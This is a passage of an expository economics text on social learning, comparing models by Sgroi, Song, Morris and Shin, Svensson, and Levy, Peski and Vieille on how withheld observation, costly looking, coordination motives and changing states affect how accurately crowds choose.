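People learn less from others who have stopped using their own signals, so it may help to keep some people from seeing others' choices. Daniel Sgroi examined this in *Optimizing Information in the Herd* (2002), where a firm or planner makes a group of "guinea pigs" choose before they can observe any choices.

In the restaurant example of the previous section, each signal is right 70 percent of the time, and a crowd that sees all earlier choices settles on the better restaurant with probability 0.845. If the first ten people must choose without seeing each other, and everyone after them sees all earlier choices, the probability rises to 0.937. If the first 20 must choose this way, it is 0.978.

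This makes the guinea pigs worse off. The first ten people are right 70 percent of the time when they can't watch each other, compared with an average of 79.6 percent when they can. Together they make about one fewer correct choice on average, while each later person's chance of choosing correctly rises by up to 9 percentage points. The arrangement raises the total number of correct choices once 11 people follow.

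Itai Arieli and Manuel Mueller-Frank found a similar effect without a planner in *Multidimensional Social Learning* (2019). People are arranged on a grid with two or more dimensions. Each person links to each preceding neighbor with probability p and sees the choices of everyone she can reach through a chain of links. If p = 1 and signals have limited strength, everyone may end up choosing wrongly. As p approaches 1 from below, the share of people who choose correctly approaches 100 percent. Because some links are missing, a few people see few or no others' choices and act on their own signals.

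A guinea pig publishes nothing except her own signal, whereas the uninformed agent in the section on better signals published nothing except the common forecast. Both can help on the complete network, but not equally. Take 20 people with signal variances of 4 and ρ = 0.9. If one of them cannot see anyone, the formula for two groups gives the following:

| One of the 20 people | Her error variance V | V of the other 19 |
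|---|---|---|
| is like everyone else | 1.189 | 1.189 |
| sees nobody and publishes her signal | 4 | 1.118 |
| has no signal and publishes the common forecast | 1.144 | 0.890 |

The guinea pig's estimate is free of the confound, but its error variance is 4, so her colleagues can't give it much weight. The ranking is reversed in the restaurant example, where someone without a signal could only copy the crowd or choose at random, and later people would learn nothing from her.

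### When it costs something to look

A cost of looking at others' choices can also keep people using their own signals. *Social Learning with Endogenous Network Formation* (Song, 2018) studies people who choose between two actions one after another. Each sees her private signal, then decides whether to pay a cost c to look at some of the earlier choices. People with very strong signals don't pay, even if paying would reveal the truth, so their choices depend only on their signals and always give later people new information.

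Song proves that those who pay eventually learn the truth if and only if the number of choices they can look at grows without limit. One or two recent choices are not enough, because each may come from someone who relied on a strong but misleading signal. In an example with signals of unlimited strength, the long-run chance of choosing correctly is 1 − c² if people can look at all earlier choices and 1 − 4c² if they can look at only one. At c = 0.1, these chances are 99 and 96 percent.

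When signals have limited strength, people can make more correct choices if observation has a cost than if it is free, and better signals can lead to fewer correct choices. Both effects appear in a simplified case with two kinds of signal. A fifth of people get signals that are right 90 percent of the time, the rest get signals that are right 60 percent of the time, and each person knows which kind she has.

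If looking is free, everyone eventually copies the crowd, which is right with a probability between 0.90 and 0.915. If looking costs 0.15, the fifth of people with good signals never look, since their signals are right 90 percent of the time and even certainty would improve their chances by only 0.10. Everyone else eventually looks and learns the truth, so 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 = 98 percent of choices are correct. If half the people have good signals instead, fewer people look, and the share of correct choices falls to 95 percent.

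However, Song measures the share of correct choices, and the comparison changes once the cost of looking is subtracted. With a fifth of the signals good, the average payoff is 0.98 − 0.12 = 0.86, which is worse than the 0.90 or more that people get when looking is free. With half of them good, it rises to 0.875, so people gain from the better signals even though they make more mistakes.

This is true whenever people can look at everyone. In the long run, a person whose signal is right with probability q gets the larger of q and 1 − c, and the average of this payoff never falls when signals become more informative. By the same reasoning, a cost high enough to keep people with the strongest signals from looking never makes people better off in the long run. So these reversals change accuracy, but they change welfare in the same direction only if the cost is a fee that somebody else collects,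 or if other people benefit from correct choices.

A laboratory experiment, *Social Learning Through Endogenous Information Acquisition*, supports the prediction that a small cost of observing others improves decisions. Participants also tended to conform, and were often less successful when they paid to observe.

### Wanting to match other people

Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin's *Social Value of Public Information* (2002) gives the best-known example. People in this model learn nothing from each other's behavior. Everyone sees the same public signal, with precision α, and their own private signal, with precision β, and then chooses a number. Each person wants to be close to the truth, with weight 1 − r, and closer to other people's choices than the average person is, with weight r. Gains and losses from being closer to others cancel out across the group, so the group as a whole benefits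 only from being close to the truth.

The public signal is useful in two ways. It gives evidence about the truth, and it also helps predict what other people will choose, because they have all seen it. People therefore give it more weight than its precision deserves. In equilibrium the weight on the private signal is

(1 − r)β / (α + (1 − r)β)

and the error variance of each person's choice is

(α + (1 − r)²β) / (α + (1 − r)β)²

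With r = 3/4 and a private signal variance of 1, these formulas give:

| Variance of public signal | Weight on private signal | Error variance | Error variance if nobody cared about matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| no public signal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 1.25 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

A poor public signal makes everybody worse off than no public signal, and reducing its variance from 20 to 8 lowers welfare further. Any reduction below 8 raises welfare. A more precise private signal always raises welfare.

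Many readers took this as an argument against openness by central banks. Lars Svensson replied in 2006 that the model mostly supports openness, because the harmful range is so small. By the formula, a slightly better public signal does harm only if r is above 1/2, meaning that people care more about matching each other than about the truth, and α is below (2r − 1)(1 − r)β. Since (2r − 1)(1 − r) is at most 1/8, which it reaches at r = 3/4, the public signal must be less than an eighth as precise as each person's private one. A central bank's forecast is unlikely to be that much worse than a typical individual's information.

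Svensson also compared having a public signal with having none. The public signal raises welfare whenever α exceeds (2r − 1)β. Since r is below 1, this always holds if the public signal is at least as precise as the private one. The original result is still mathematically correct, but Svensson's reply shows that it is of little use in deciding whether real institutions should publish less.

Wanting to match others can also help. In *Social Learning with Coordination Motives* (Song, 2015), communities act one after another. Each receives a signal and may see what earlier communities did, and its members gain when more of them choose the same action. In large enough communities, this incentive to match makes people more likely to choose correctly.

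### Crowds that agree too much

The model closest to the one about equal signals is in Levy, Peski and Vieille's *Stationary social learning in a changing environment*. Its state also changes, but people choose between two actions instead of publishing a number. The state is 0 or 1 and switches with a small probability λ each period. A new population arrives every period, and each person sees the choices of n randomly drawn people from the period before. She may then pay c for a signal that is right with probability π, and she earns 1 if her choice matches the current state.

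Someone who sees no one else's choice buys the signal and gets π − c. Seeing one other person's choice does not raise her payoff. Let π = 0.8, c = 0.1 and λ = 0.01. In equilibrium, about 4 percent of people buy a signal and the rest copy the choice they see, which matches the current state 70 percent of the time. Copying therefore has a payoff of 0.70, the same as buying (0.80 − 0.10). If copying had a higher payoff, nobody would buy, choices would stop following the state, and copying would become useless.

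Seeing two choices doesn't help either. A person who sees one 0 and one 1 learns nothing about the state from them, so she buys a signal. Her signal does add new information, which might let people who see two matching choices copy them safely. Suppose they all do, and nearly everyone is choosing 0. If a small share x of people choose 1, about 2x of the next cohort see a mixed pair and buy signals. The share choosing 1 is therefore multiplied by 2π = 1.6 each period while the state is 1, and by 2(1 − π) = 0.4 each period while the state is 0.

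The minority shrinks more in a period in state 0 than it grows in a period in state 1, and over time the two states are equally common. The minority therefore keeps shrinking until the crowd can no longer react, and the crowd's choice gives no information about the state. People would then do better to buy signals, so this can't be an equilibrium. In equilibrium, some people who see two matching choices must also buy signals, which they do only if the payoff from copying is at most π − c.

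When signals vary in strength instead of being simply right or wrong, seeing two choices is strictly worse than seeing one if signals cost something and the state changes rarely enough. Everyone who sees one choice has some evidence to start from, but those who see two choices that differ have none. The loss is slight if the state hardly ever changes, because such mixed pairs are then very rare.

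When the state is fixed, by contrast, a population in which everyone sees at least two earlier choices eventually chooses correctly, as Abhijit Banerjee and Drew Fudenberg showed in 2004. Levy, Peski and Vieille (2024) prove in *Supplement to "Stationary Social Learning in a Changing Environment"* that this remains true when signals are costly. The guarantee no longer holds if there is even a tiny chance that the state will change.

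Larger samples help only if signals are inaccurate enough. When people observe three choices, the state rarely changes, and signals are cheap and right more than 87.3 percent of the time, there is an equilibrium in which people again get only π − c. If signals are less accurate, people who see three matching choices can copy them, and only those who see a mixed sample need signals. Numerical results from Levy and colleagues show that better signals make everyone worse off in this range.

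The growth factors of the minority explain the result. With three observed choices, they are 3π when the crowd is wrong and 3(1 − π) when it is right. At π = 0.70, the minority shrinks by a factor of 0.9 a period while the crowd is right and grows by a factor of 2.1 while it is wrong. In the long run the growth and the shrinkage must balance, so the share of time during which the crowd is wrong is

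ln(1/0.9) / (ln(1/0.9) + ln 2.1) = 0.124

If the signals are almost free and the state almost never changes, this gives:

| Signal is right | Minority's factor when the crowd is right | Minority's factor when the crowd is wrong | Crowd is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.90 | 2.10 | 87.6% |
| 72% | 0.84 | 2.16 | 81.5% |
| 75% | 0.75 | 2.25 | 75.0% |

(When signals are right 75 percent of the time, the formula alone would give 73.8 percent, but people who see three matching choices would then prefer their own signals, and this keeps the crowd's accuracy from falling below π.) Beyond this point the crowd is exactly as accurate as a single signal, so signals must be right almost 88 percent of the time before people do as well as they did when signals were right 70 percent of the time.

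Precise signals do harm because the people who buy them agree with each other. While the majority is right, better signals rarely produce dissenters, and the few who remain soon disappear. When the state changes, the new majority has to grow from a much smaller group. Anything that preserves disagreement can help, including samples drawn from further in the past, as an earlier version of *Stationary social learning in a changing environment* points out.

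If signals are precise and expensive, people who see two choices of one kind and one of the other learn to choose the minority action. Crowds converge quickly on a correct choice and leave an outdated one slowly, so a lone dissenter is more likely to be early in responding to a change than late. This resembles anti-imitation, but here the dissenter's choice is informative because of when people see it, whereas anti-imitation removes a confound.

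The losses disappear if signals are free and can be arbitrarily strong. In that case, the crowd's accuracy approaches 100 percent as the state changes less and less often, whatever the sample size.

### What is different about equal signals

None of the mechanisms in the models of Vives, Amador and Weill, or Morris and Shin can explain the harm on the complete network. People there don't want to match each other, so they can't coordinate too much, and they don't use their own signals less. In the example with 20 people, 19 have signals with variance 4 and one at first has no signal. When she gets a signal as good as the others', they raise the weight on their own signals from 0.22 to 0.30, because their forecast has become worse. Their estimates then contain more new information, but their successors can no longer separate it from the old information.

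The role of noise also differs. In the example with firms, everyone knows the public information and can subtract it from the average, and the loss comes from noise in the average, which the subtraction magnifies. If firms saw the average without noise, they would learn the truth at once, however little weight each put on its own signal. On the complete network, the harm occurs even though everyone sees the estimates exactly.

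Levy and colleagues' model of crowds that agree too much is more closely related, and they draw the comparison themselves. Both models need people to differ. In Levy and colleagues' model, the useful differences arise by chance, when people with equally good signals get different answers, and less precise signals make this happen more often. Dasaratha and colleagues' model needs signals that differ in quality, and people know these differences in advance.

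Lowering the accuracy of everyone's signals from 75 to 70 percent therefore helps a crowd whose members each see three choices, but on a complete network with equal signals, lowering everyone's signal quality equally always hurts.
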